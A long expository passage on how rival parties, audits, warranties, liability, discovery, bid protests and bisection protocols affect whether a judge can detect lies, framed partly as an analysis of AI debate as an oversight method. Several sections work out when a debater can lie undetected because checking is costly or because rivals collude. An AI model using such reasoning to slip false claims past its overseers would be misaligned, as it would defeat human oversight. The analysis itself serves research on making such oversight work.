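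Now add another party that has a 50% chance of proving to the buyer whether the parts will last. The supplier expects such proof to bring the buyer's belief to 70% on average, because that is what its own evidence suggests. If it stays silent, it therefore expects the buyer to end up at 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%. Showing its evidence would now gain it only 10 points, which isn't worth the cost, so it leaves the job to the other party. (The example holds the buyer's reading of silence fixed at 50%.)

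The theorem behind this concerns two people who hold different beliefs but agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own. When disclosure costs money, a party that hides good news to avoid the expense expects the judge to learn some of it anyway. As a result, each party may hold back so much that the judge is worse off than with one party alone. Kartik and colleagues find that this can happen even when the parties have opposite biases.

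When hiding evidence is costly, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the supplier's evidence puts the chance at only 30%, the buyer still estimates 50% if the supplier stays silent, and hiding the evidence has a cost equivalent to 15 points. Alone, the supplier hides it, because the 20 points it gains exceed the cost. If another party has a 50% chance of proving the truth, the supplier expects the buyer's estimate after silence to average 40%. Hiding the evidence would then gain only 10 points, so the supplier discloses it. Each party's disclosure encourages the other's, and the judge always benefits from the additional party.

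Concealing information can lead to a penalty if the truth comes out later. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Debate is better suited to a supplier in a trade with that kind of enforcement than to one that mainly worries about giving away its process.

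They also consider a party that can falsify its evidence at a cost, a case between cheap talk and evidence that nobody can fake. In the equilibrium they study, weaker parties exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the judge can infer the truth. The strongest parties all make the highest possible claim, so the judge can't tell them apart. Better outside information reduces the reward for exaggerating, so fewer parties make the highest claim and everyone wastes less effort. A rival that can supply such information may therefore make a party more honest even before the rival says anything.

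Costs also affect who testifies. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study two parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost and must pay a fixed cost to testify. The parties never both testify, and neither does when the truth is close to what the judge already believed. Silence from both sides can therefore mean that the judge's belief needed little correction.

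### Arguing parties compared with an investigator

A buyer that doubts what a debate would reveal could send its own engineer to investigate instead. Legal scholars make a similar comparison between adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their cases, and inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge investigates.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin modelled both procedures and found the adversarial one strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Gentzkow and Kamenica say the comparison is between two advocates with independent pieces of evidence and an investigator with only one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the additional piece of evidence.

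Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached the less favourable conclusion that neither procedure is better in all cases. In their model, the parties have better information and the investigator is neutral. The adversarial judge bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable evidence from each side, while the investigator averages a sample. Extreme results can be unrepresentative, but an investigator may have to rely on a smaller or poorer sample.

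Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared the two systems in the laboratory. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, studied the cases most relevant to private information, those in which the decisive fact never comes out. Shin had predicted that judges in the two systems would interpret the missing fact in systematically different ways. The participants didn't reason as he had proposed, but those judging under the adversarial procedure were more likely to divide the money at stake equally.

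An equal division rewards a party that has hidden the decisive fact, though it is a natural response to not knowing who is right. A debate judge must name one winner, so the nearest equivalent is a coin toss, which gives the party with something to hide an even chance of winning.

### How people read silence in experiments

Unraveling depends on the judge treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding unfavourable information was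 often a sensible response to trusting receivers.

Competition doesn't necessarily make buyers more careful. Benndorf and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang that compared a monopoly seller with competing sellers. Competition should bring out the information even when buyers are unsophisticated. But buyers weren't sceptical enough in either case, and they were even less sceptical under competition. Perhaps they trusted the sellers to keep each other honest. If buyers in a supplier debate behave the same way, the presence of a rival who can't check the claims might do harm by making them less sceptical.

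People with information to disclose make mistakes too. In an earlier experiment, Benndorf and colleagues had participants play workers who could pay to reveal their productivity. Workers who revealed it received a wage equal to their productivity, minus the cost, while the rest received the average productivity of everyone who had stayed silent. Theory predicted that 83.3% would reveal their productivity, but only slightly more than half did in the main version.

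The later experiment tested whether this was because people find the chain of reasoning difficult. The most productive worker can see the benefit of revealing without thinking much about anyone else. A less productive one has to predict that the better workers will reveal, which lowers the wage for those who stay silent. The experimenters removed the need to predict by giving participants five minutes to watch each other's current choices and change their own as often as they liked. They also varied the cost of revealing. When the cost was low and choices were visible, 95% revealed their productivity.

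That is close to complete unraveling, but a formula set the wages. It always paid silent workers exactly the average productivity of those who stayed silent, as a perfectly sceptical employer would, so the experiment shows that senders can come close to complete unraveling when the receiver makes no mistakes. With human buyers, as in Jin and colleagues' game, both senders and buyers have to reason correctly about what silence implies.

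Disclosure is often incomplete outside the laboratory as well. Benndorf and colleagues cite a study of business schools that publicised only the rankings in which they had done well. Another study found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, all low-fat products had a label but unhealthy ones often did not. Manufacturers of unhealthy products evidently expected many shoppers not to treat a missing label as a warning.

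Experience may help. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism when there was no repeated feedback, and Benndorf and colleagues report that feedback moved players in that game towards the equilibrium. A company that buys parts every month can learn what a missing test report usually means if it can measure the parts when they arrive. It can't learn the same about missing records for waste solvent, because it never finds out where the solvent went.

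## Audits, warranties, liability and the rules of purchasing and courts

A buyer who wants to know where the solvent went can hire an inspector to read the treatment plant's receipts, follow a lorry or test the river. If the inspector catches the supplier in a lie, the buyer can penalise the supplier. Such inspections and penalties counter premise 1c, that a supplier can make claims without evidence and without a later penalty, and they work even if the rival knows nothing.

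### How often a buyer has to check

Audits cost money, so the buyer would like to run few of them. Suppose a lie gains the supplier g, and the buyer audits the claim with probability a. A supplier that the audit catches gives back g and pays a fine F. Lying then brings in (1 − a)g − aF on average, so it doesn't pay when

a ≥ g / (g + F).

If g is $100,000 and F is $400,000, auditing one claim in five is enough. At $30,000 per audit, that costs an average of $6,000 per contract. Without a fine, the buyer would have to audit every claim.

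The buyer can also save money by choosing which claims to audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled a firm that raises money for a project and alone learns what it earned, unless somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on the firm's earnings, because the firm would always report whatever figure let it pay least. The best contract with fixed rules therefore sets one repayment and requires an audit only when the firm says it has earned too little to pay. This is roughly how a bond works, with bankruptcy proceedings as the audit. Similarly, a buyer has little reason to audit a supplier that admits to a high scrap rate.

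Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than fixed rules. In his example, the project earns either a lot or a little, and the fixed rule requires an audit whenever the firm reports low earnings. A firm that lied would lose everything, which is more than enough to keep it honest, so the investor can skip some audits without tempting the firm to lie. If the firm's owner regarded ruin as infinitely bad, audits could be almost as rare as the investor liked.

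But real penalties are limited. If the supplier can pay only $50,000 on top of returning its gain, the buyer must audit two claims in three, at an average cost of $20,000 per contract. If the supplier has already spent the gain and owns nothing else, no number of audits will deter it. The buyer could ask for a deposit before signing, though this might exclude a small, honest supplier that can't raise the money.

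Townsend also assumes that audits always reveal the truth. With the original fine of $400,000, an auditor who spots only half of all lies would have to check two claims in five to deter lying. One who spots fewer than a fifth couldn't deter it even by checking every claim. Auditors can also wrongly fine honest suppliers. If they did so in one audit in a hundred and audited one claim in five, honest suppliers would pay an average of $800 per contract in fines.

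Townsend's model also does not include an independent auditor whom the firm could bribe. A supplier facing a loss of $500,000 would pay any smaller bribe to avoid it. Suppose a lie gains the supplier $100,000 and the auditor checks one claim in five. If the auditor will keep quiet for $200,000, each lie costs an average of $40,000 in bribes, so lying pays again. A larger fine lets the buyer audit less often but also raises the bribe a guilty supplier would pay.

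Finally, the buyer may be tempted to skip its own audits. If the threat of an audit deters lying, the audits find nothing, and each one wastes $30,000. But once suppliers expect the buyer to skip audits, they have a reason to lie. If the buyer keeps the $500,000 it recovers from each liar, an audit is worth its cost only when the buyer thinks at least 6% of claims are false, so some lying would persist. In Townsend's random scheme, both sides agree in advance on the odds of an audit, and a device they both trust makes the random draw. A buyer could get a similar effect by letting someone else choose which claims to audit.

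### Guarantees against bad results

A supplier can also agree in advance to pay if its claim turns out to be false. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a jeweller who promises to take back a diamond if an independent party finds that it weighs less than stated. This guarantee makes the jeweller's statement close to verifiable evidence, and unraveling can follow. How well a car is built is harder to describe or check, but breakdowns are easy to see, so the maker can guarantee against them.

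Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to the buyer if it works and $400 if it breaks, and only the seller knows how often its machines break. The seller can charge $1,000 and promise to pay the buyer $600 if it breaks. The buyer then gets $1,000 of value either way, so doesn't need to know the breakdown rate.

The seller might instead offer the machine for $900 without a warranty. If one machine in twenty breaks, the warranty costs the seller only $30 on average and leaves it with $970, so it would lose money by dropping the warranty. If three in ten break, the warranty costs $180 and leaves $820, so the seller would rather have the $900. But a machine that unreliable is worth only $820 to the buyer on average. Whatever the breakdown rate, the seller gains by dropping the warranty only if the machine without it is worth less than $900 to the buyer, so a buyer who works this out will refuse the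 offer.

Grossman proved a more general version of this for a single seller and buyers who dislike risk. Good and bad sellers all end up offering a full warranty, so the warranty doesn't tell the buyer how good the product is, but it also means the buyer doesn't need to know. He contrasts this with a 1977 model by Michael Spence, in which many sellers compete and the better ones signal their quality by offering larger warranties. Either result would help a buyer choosing between two suppliers. If both offer full warranties and their machines cost the same to make, the supplier with the more reliable machine can afford to charge less, so the buyer can compare prices.

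Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown. In practice, a buyer with a full warranty may run a machine too hard. A maker that excludes misuse from the warranty can expect arguments with buyers about what caused a failure. Palfrey and Romer (1983), in *Warranties, Performance, and the Resolution of Buyer-Seller Disputes*, modelled such arguments and examined how different ways of settling them affect prices, warranties and the likelihood of a dispute.

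Buyers sometimes reject an offer because of its warranty. The US Air Force turned down a $5.1 million bid for roofing work over concerns about the warranty's coverage of hail and wind damage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, found this reasonable, according to Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid*.

A warranty is much less useful when nobody would notice a failure. A supplier could promise a refund if its solvent got into the river, but the promise is worth little unless somebody tests the water.

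### Liability in an experimental market

The law can also make sellers liable for a bad product even when they have promised nothing. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested how well such liability works in their 936-person experiment on credence goods. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive repair, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the customer if it solved the problem and nothing if it didn't. The expensive repair always worked. Each group of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds, and anyone who didn't trade in a round got 1.6 points.

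Sellers could cheat by doing the cheap repair for a customer who needed the expensive one, or by doing the cheap repair and charging for the expensive one. (They could also do an expensive repair that the customer didn't need, but this was rare in most versions.) The experimenters tried every combination of four safeguards:

- Liability: the seller had to do a repair that solved the problem.
- Verifiability: the customer could see which repair the seller had done, and the seller had to charge the price for that repair.
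- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: customers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one.

The table shows the results without reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Safeguard | Trade, one assigned seller | Efficiency, one assigned seller | Trade, choice of four sellers | Efficiency, choice of four sellers |
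|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 88% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 98% | 88% |

With one assigned seller, liability came fairly close to producing full efficiency, but verifiability made almost no difference. Standard theory had predicted that either one would be enough for full efficiency in this setting.

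Verifiability was supposed to work through prices. The expensive repair costs the seller 4 points more, so a seller who also charges 4 points more for it earns the same profit on both repairs and has no reason to do the wrong one. But sellers chose such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally if everyone were honest but give the seller a profit of 4 on the cheap repair and only 2 on the expensive one. With verifiability alone, customers who needed the expensive repair got the cheap one 60% of the time. They could see which repair they had received, but could not know beforehand which one they needed.

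Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade, but didn't make sellers more honest. With competition but no other safeguards, 73% of customers who needed the expensive repair got the cheap one, compared with 53% when each customer had one assigned seller, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sellers competed on price and couldn't criticise each other, so this wasn't a test of debate. The result suggests that a buyer can't count on a second supplier to keep the first one honest if neither can expose the other.

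When reputation was the only safeguard, trade rose from 45% to 63%, and the share of cheap repairs that sellers billed as expensive ones fell from 88% to 62%. But sellers didn't do the inadequate repair any less often, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting. They mention earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation had a large effect, possibly because customers always found out when a seller cheated. So a supplier's reputation is probably a better guide to its delivery times, which customers see, than to its waste disposal.

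Some sellers were honest without any safeguard. With no liability, verifiability, reputation or competition, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds.

Dulleck and colleagues say that customers pay far higher prices under liability, but the difference looks modest in their averages. With one assigned seller and no verifiability, customers paid 7.8 points with liability and 7.1 without it. When they could choose among sellers, they paid about 5.4 either way.

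The main reason for caution is that the experiment made liability perfect. The rules prevented sellers from doing an inadequate repair, so no customer had to sue. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets. For example, a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain, and a treatment's outcome may depend partly on what the patient does.

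The chance that a cheated buyer notices, sues and wins plays the same role as *a* in the audit formula. If the court only makes the supplier return what it gained, F is zero, and lying is profitable unless every cheated buyer wins. Even a very large penalty may not deter lying about the solvent, because the buyer will probably never notice.

### Getting at the other side's records

None of these measures needs a rival, but courts also let opposing parties investigate each other. In US civil cases this is called discovery, and the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let each party demand relevant documents from the other and question its people under oath before trial. For example, a supplier that sued a competitor for falsely advertising its scrap rate could ask for the competitor's scrap log. This would undermine premise 1b, that the rival can't learn the relevant facts in time.

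Discovery also makes silence easier to interpret, because the production manager may have to say under oath whether the log exists. If the supplier destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the supplier.

At the trial, each side's lawyer can cross-examine the other side's witnesses. Suppose the manager testifies that the factory scraps one part in a thousand. The rival's lawyer might ask how many parts the factory made and how much scrap metal it sold in March, then produce a scrap dealer's receipt for a much larger amount. The lawyer can show that the manager's answers conflict without knowing the true scrap rate. But a well-prepared witness can give vague answers. A lawyer can also use questions to suggest that an honest supplier is hiding something, which is the danger in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

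Discovery can be slow and expensive, and it can't produce a record that nobody made. A company that expects lawsuits may write less down. A private buyer can't compel suppliers to hand over their records, though it can make disclosure a condition of bidding.

The supplier may still worry about revealing its secrets to a competitor. A court can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. US government purchasing also uses protective orders, in a setting much closer to the supplier debate.

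### Bid protests

A company that loses a bid for a US federal contract can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), arguing that the agency broke the rules in choosing the winner. If the case involves confidential material, GAO can issue a protective order. Its regulations then allow lawyers who play no part in their client's competitive decisions, usually outside lawyers, to apply to see the material, which may include the winner's proposal. They may use it to argue the case but can't show it to their client, and GAO can penalise those who break the order. Outside experts can also apply, which helps when a lawyer wouldn't understand a technical claim.

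This lets the losing company's side challenge claims that the company itself can't see. But the lawyer can't ask the client's engineers whether a figure in the winner's proposal is plausible, so some lies that a rival would recognise may go undetected.

GAO (2025) received 1,688 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, including 1,617 protests. It decided 380 on their merits and sustained 53, or 14%. The sustain rate was between 13% and 16% in every year from 2021 to 2025 except 2023, when it was 31%. Bloomberg Law's *GAO Protest Sustain Rate Returns to Usual Level, Report Says* (2024) attributes the 2023 rate to a dispute over one $50 billion procurement, which produced more than 100 successful protests.

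Many other protesters get some relief without a decision because the agency decides to correct the problem itself. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* says that GAO's "effectiveness rate", which was 52% in 2025, counts these cases along with sustained protests. It also notes that many companies take their protests to the Court of Federal Claims, so GAO's figures don't cover all disputes.

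A protest is mainly about whether the agency followed its own rules, and agencies don't have to say why they took corrective action, so the 52% doesn't measure how often winning suppliers lie. The most common reasons for sustaining a protest in 2025 were unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable cost or price evaluations, and unreasonable rejections of proposals. Only three cases that year had oral hearings, so these disputes involve much less questioning of witnesses than a trial.

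One protest shows that a rival can successfully challenge an award but may gain little from doing so. The Air Force required bidders to offer portable satellite terminals that already had a certain military certification when proposals were submitted. ATP offered a certified terminal at a total price of about $300 million. Its competitor iGov offered one for about $180 million that would need modification and then a new certification. The Air Force chose iGov, ATP protested, and GAO agreed that the award was unreasonable. ATP said it would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

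The decisive fact was whether a competitor's terminal had the certification, which was easy to establish even though the product was not ATP's own. GAO faulted the Air Force and did not accuse iGov of lying. The Air Force then declined to reconsider the award, citing cost, delay and national security, and agreed to pay only the cost of ATP's protest. Such refusals are unusual. GAO reported no case in fiscal year 2026 in which an agency failed to follow its recommendations fully.

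People also disagree about how much a losing bidder must know before it can see the agency's records. According to GAO's *Bid Protests* (2025), Congress asked GAO to propose changes to the standard a protest must meet for the bidder to get that access, and a way to make unsuccessful protesters pay other parties' costs. GAO proposed clarifying the standard and stayed neutral on the costs. A strict standard discourages companies from filing protests just to search a competitor's papers, but it also blocks companies that can't identify a competitor's lie until they see those papers.

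A private buyer could use part of this arrangement. It might require each supplier to open certain records to an independent engineer, chosen by the rival supplier but allowed to report only to the buyer. The engineer would have a reason to look hard for false claims, and the rival would learn little about the supplier's process.

### Why suppliers rarely debate

Buyers may have good reasons not to show suppliers each other's pitches. In the forum thread about the paper by Irving and colleagues, Dai thought it was hard to make a contest between people fully zero-sum, and gave collusion to raise prices as an example.

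Suppose two suppliers can each fill an order at a cost of $100,000, and the buyer would pay up to $120,000. If they compete, the price should fall to about $100,000. If they agree to take turns winning at $119,000, each earns an average profit of $9,500 per contract. Every contest still has one winner and one loser, so a judge who looks at one contest at a time may not notice the agreement. Seeing each other's pitches would help the suppliers check that neither is breaking it.

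Sellers could also agree not to expose each other's lies. This would undermine what the buyer infers from a rival's silence, even about claims the rival could easily refute. A buyer who thinks the rival would expose nine lies in ten will take its silence as strong support for a claim, even though the rival has promised to say nothing.

The buyer can make collusion between suppliers harder by showing each supplier the other's technical claims while keeping the prices secret, or by inviting a new supplier that is not part of the agreement. The buyer could also pay a reward for proving a claim false, as long as the reward is worth more than the rival's continued cooperation. Bid protests reduce the risk of collusion because confidential material goes to lawyers who take no part in their clients' pricing decisions.

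Irving argues that debate between people works less well than it might partly because insiders, such as lawyers and tenured professors, write the rules. That is plausible but doesn't explain everything. Lawyers have had a large part in writing the rules of US courts, and those rules force parties to hand over documents that hurt their case. In the supplier debate, nobody can force the parties to hand over such documents, and better rules of argument wouldn't change that.

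Another author thought that people could probably hold much better debates, but that working out how would be hard and the gains "not huge". He also mentioned the failings of institutions and a public goods problem, since whoever develops a better way to debate has to pay for work that everyone else can copy. This is a reasonable answer to Dai's question about why nobody had already done it. A company that buys parts a few times a year may find it cheaper to ask for a warranty and test a sample.

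## Results of a costly computation that the other side has not run

Suppose a city invites two engineering firms, Alice's and Bob's, to bid for a flood barrier. It gives both firms the same seabed survey, tide records and simulation program. Alice runs a six-week simulation of her design, then tells the city that a five-metre wall will hold back the worst storm in 200 years. Bob has the same inputs and could repeat her simulation, but he hasn't, so on the day of the debate he doesn't know whether she is telling the truth.

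This is the second argument from the forum thread, with engineering firms instead of AI debaters. Alice has run a private computation, meaning that both sides have the inputs but only she knows the result. An insurer is in a similar position if it spends a month running an actuarial model on mortality tables that its rival also has, then bids to take over a pension scheme. But if the insurer keeps the model secret, its rival can't repeat the calculation however much it spends, and the claim again depends on private facts.

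Alice can lie safely only if Bob can't verify her claim during the debate (premise 2c). Whether he can verify it depends on the kind of result she reports.

### Cheap and expensive checks

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For a number with hundreds of digits, the search may take years, while the multiplication still takes a moment. Alice gains nothing by lying about the factors, because Bob or the judge can multiply them.

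It can also be easier to check that a solution exists than that no better one does. Larson and Sandholm (2003), in *Miscomputing Ratio*, give the example of delivery companies that bid for jobs. A job's value to a company depends on how it fits into the existing schedule, and working that out exactly is a hard optimisation problem. If a company says it can serve forty addresses by driving 300 kilometres, it can show the route, and anyone can add up the distances. If it says that no shorter route exists, it usually has no such simple proof. Bob can refute that claim with a shorter route, but he has to find one first.

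Some results can be checked without repeating the computation, even when no shortcut is obvious. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check the answer, Bob can multiply the second table by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the first table by the result, and see whether this matches the answer multiplied by the same random column. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong answer passes the test at most half the time, so it passes twenty independent tests less than once in a million.

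Bob can also check a sample if the computation splits into independent parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a debate protocol around this idea. In its example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a subject support her claim, which counts as true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites in support. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the cited papers at random, and about a 94% chance if he checks ten.

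Sampling fails if Alice claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, because a single false entry could change the majority and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Bob wins if he shows that her claim is this sensitive to small errors.

The same reasoning applies to some engineering claims. Suppose Alice simulates 10,000 separate storms and says that the wall held in 9,900 of them, while the city requires 9,500. If it actually held in fewer than 9,500, more than 400 of her reported successes are false, and Bob has about a 95% chance of finding one by rerunning 75 of the reported successes, chosen at random. If the city requires 9,900, one false report could be enough to get her the contract, and a small sample would probably miss it.

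The hardest case for Bob is one long simulation in which each moment depends on the one before. An early error can change everything that follows, and he may know of no way to check the final result except to run the whole simulation himself.

### Finding the first disputed step

Even then, the judge doesn't have to repeat the simulation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a client with a weak computer can hand a computation to several servers and get the right answer as long as one of them is honest. With two parties who disagree, the method works as follows:

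1. Alice and Bob agree on the program and its inputs, so they agree on the starting state. A state is everything in the computer's memory after a given step.
2. Both run the program. They commit to the states they reach by giving the judge fingerprints of them. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the whole state, and the method assumes that nobody can find two states with the same one.
3. If their final fingerprints differ, the judge asks for the fingerprints at the halfway point. If those match, the dispute must lie in the second half. If they differ, it must lie in the first half.
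4. The judge keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step remains. Alice and Bob agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
5. The judge carries out that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

This halving is called bisection. Suppose a program starts with 1 and, at each of eight steps, doubles the number and adds 1. Bob gives the correct result, 511, but Alice says 527. They both have 31 after step 4, so the dispute is in the second half. After step 6 Alice has 131 and Bob has 127, and after step 5 she has 65 and he has 63. They first disagree at step 5, so the judge checks that step, finds that 2 × 31 + 1 = 63, and rules against Alice. She could have put the false step somewhere else, but she needed at least one, because correct steps from the agreed start lead only to 511.

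Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so a computation of 2^30 steps (about a billion) needs only 30 rounds, and doubling its length adds one more. The judge doesn't need the whole memory for the final check, because the fingerprints come from a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a party reveal one piece of the memory and prove that it belongs to the state.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a version with fewer rounds, in which one party gives several fingerprints at a time and the other points to the first it disputes. With 32 fingerprints per round, a dispute over a billion steps takes six rounds. A party that doesn't answer in time loses.

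Bisection already protects large sums of money in disputes over blockchain computations. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and computing on it is expensive because they all repeat the same work. An "optimistic rollup" does most of the computation elsewhere and posts the results, which stand unless somebody disputes them, usually within a week. Arbitrum, one of the largest, introduced a new dispute procedure called BoLD in February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that about $10 billion in assets is at stake and that an honest party has to post at most about 60 messages in a challenge.

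Bisection becomes harder to use when two honest parties can get different results. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics processors often add in different orders, so bisection could blame an honest party for a rounding difference.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to training and running neural networks, with software that forces every processor to add in the same order. The software made a one-billion-parameter language model about 60% slower. The judge first finds the disputed training step, then the disputed operation within that step, and needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts differences small enough to come from rounding and looks for larger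 ones.

Two engineering firms would need to agree on much more than the order of addition. If Alice simulates the water in ten-metre squares and Bob uses fifty-metre squares, they are running different programs, and bisection can't show which one models the sea more accurately.

### Bob still has to run the computation

Bisection reduces the judge's work, but Bob must still run the program to the halfway point himself to tell whether Alice's halfway fingerprint is right. If he hasn't run it, he could ask the judge to check a random step, but if Alice made one false step in a billion, the chance of finding it is one in a billion. Arun and colleagues note that refereed delegation at least doubles the total computing work, because at least two parties must run the computation.

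If Bob hasn't run the program before the debate, an obvious remedy is to adjourn while he checks Alice's result. He may not need the six weeks her run took, because he can check its parts in parallel, while she had to run them in order. Suppose Alice must hand over the program's complete state at 1,000 evenly spaced points. Bob starts a separate computer from each state and checks whether it reaches the next. If the starting state and every stretch are correct, so is her final answer. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so with 1,000 computers like hers he could finish in about an hour.

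This makes premise 2c less plausible for a well-funded rival, though the total amount of computing stays the same. The states can also be large. Arun and colleagues estimate that 100 checkpoints from training an eight-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes.

All of this also assumes a fixed program with definite states. An ordinary argument has no list of states to compare, and sometimes neither side can find the flaw in it.

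### When checking is worth the cost

Suppose checking costs Bob c, and catching a lie earns him V, either because he wins the contract or because he collects a deposit that Alice forfeits. If he thinks she is lying with probability π, checking earns him πV on average, so it pays only when

π ≥ c / V.

If a check costs Bob $10,000 (c) and the contract is worth $200,000 to him (V), the threshold is 5%. If Alice lies 4.9% of the time, a check earns him $9,800 on average, which is less than it costs, so he doesn't check. If the contract is worth less to him than the cost of a check, he never checks.

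But if Bob never checks, Alice has no reason to limit herself to 4.9%. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) shows that in equilibrium both sides choose at random, as with the buyer who is tempted to skip its own audits. Alice lies just often enough to make Bob indifferent between checking and not checking. If he loses nothing by missing a lie, she lies with probability c/V. Bob checks just often enough to make Alice indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

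Suppose Alice gains $300,000 if Bob misses her lie and forfeits a $200,000 deposit to him if he catches it. Bob then checks 60% of the time, since at that rate Alice's expected loss from lying (0.6 × $200,000) equals her expected gain (0.4 × $300,000). The table shows what happens as checking becomes more expensive. The last column uses the earlier formula for an opponent's silence.

| Cost of checking | Claims that are lies | Claims that are lies Bob misses | Belief in an unrefuted claim |
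|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 2% | 98% |
| $50,000 | 25% | 10% | 88% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 20% | 71% |

The argument from private computation is therefore weaker than it first seems when a check costs little compared with the stakes, because Alice can't lie often and the judge can mostly trust Bob's silence. It is much stronger when a check costs half of what Bob would gain from it. Even the first row may be optimistic for a single contract, because Bob can't observe how often Alice lies and has to guess.

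A bigger reward for catching lies makes Alice lie less, but it doesn't make Bob check more. If the deposit rises to $600,000 and checking costs $10,000, Alice lies 1.7% of the time and Bob checks a third of the time. He misses a larger share of her lies, but she tells fewer, so undetected lies fall from 2% of claims to 1.1%. Mamageishvili and Felten show that fining Bob for missing a lie also makes Alice lie less. With the original deposit, a $200,000 fine would halve the rate of lying at which checking becomes worthwhile for Bob, to 2.5%, though it might discourage smaller firms from bidding.

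Bob also has other uses for his computers. Larson and Sandholm studied an auction in which bidders have to compute what the item is worth to them. When computing is free up to a deadline, each bidder can do no better than to work only on its own valuation. When computing costs money, bidders may work on their rivals' valuations instead, and the result can be arbitrarily worse for the bidders as a group than if somebody had coordinated their computing. Similarly, Bob can't use the hours he spends on Alice's simulation to improve his own barrier. Alice could exploit this by making many claims that take a lot of computing to check. If she makes fifty claims, one of them false, and he has time to check only five at random, he has a 90% chance of missing the false one.

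Limited computing power can hurt an honest Alice too. In the forum thread about the paper by Irving and colleagues, Dai pointed out that an honest debater who has to estimate her confidence will sometimes be overconfident. Bob could pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one she was most overconfident about.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain developers met the same problem before anyone proposed AI debate. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named it the verifier's dilemma. Miners, who maintain a blockchain, compete to add new entries and earn a reward for each success. They are also supposed to check each other's entries, but they earn nothing for doing so. A miner who does a long check falls behind, while one who skips it may build on an invalid entry and lose the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a network-wide disruption of Bitcoin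 in July 2015 to this dilemma.

In an optimistic rollup, one honest checker is enough to protect everyone, but checkers go unpaid as long as every posted result is correct (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, *One Node, Two Roles*, 2026). *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, on an Ethereum research forum, summarises Felten's view: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

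Bob has a better reason to check than most of these verifiers, since he loses the contract if Alice's lie succeeds. But this advantage shrinks as more firms bid, because each can hope that another will check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, adding checkers doesn't change the chance that at least one of them checks a claim, but it raises the rate of false claims. In their numerical example, that rate nearly quadruples when the number of checkers rises from one to twelve.

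A buyer's own evaluation committee can have a similar problem. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Overcoming free riding in multi-party computations*, imagine eleven academics who each read one of a job candidate's papers and vote on whether it is good. Each values a correct decision at $1,000 and the time to read a paper at $400, so a member who reads gets at most $600. If everyone else reads, one member's vote changes the decision only about a quarter of the time, and a guess is right in half of those cases. Guessing is therefore worth about $875, so everyone reading is not an equilibrium. Asking members one after another can help, because a member who learns that the earlier votes haven't settled the decision has more reason to read.

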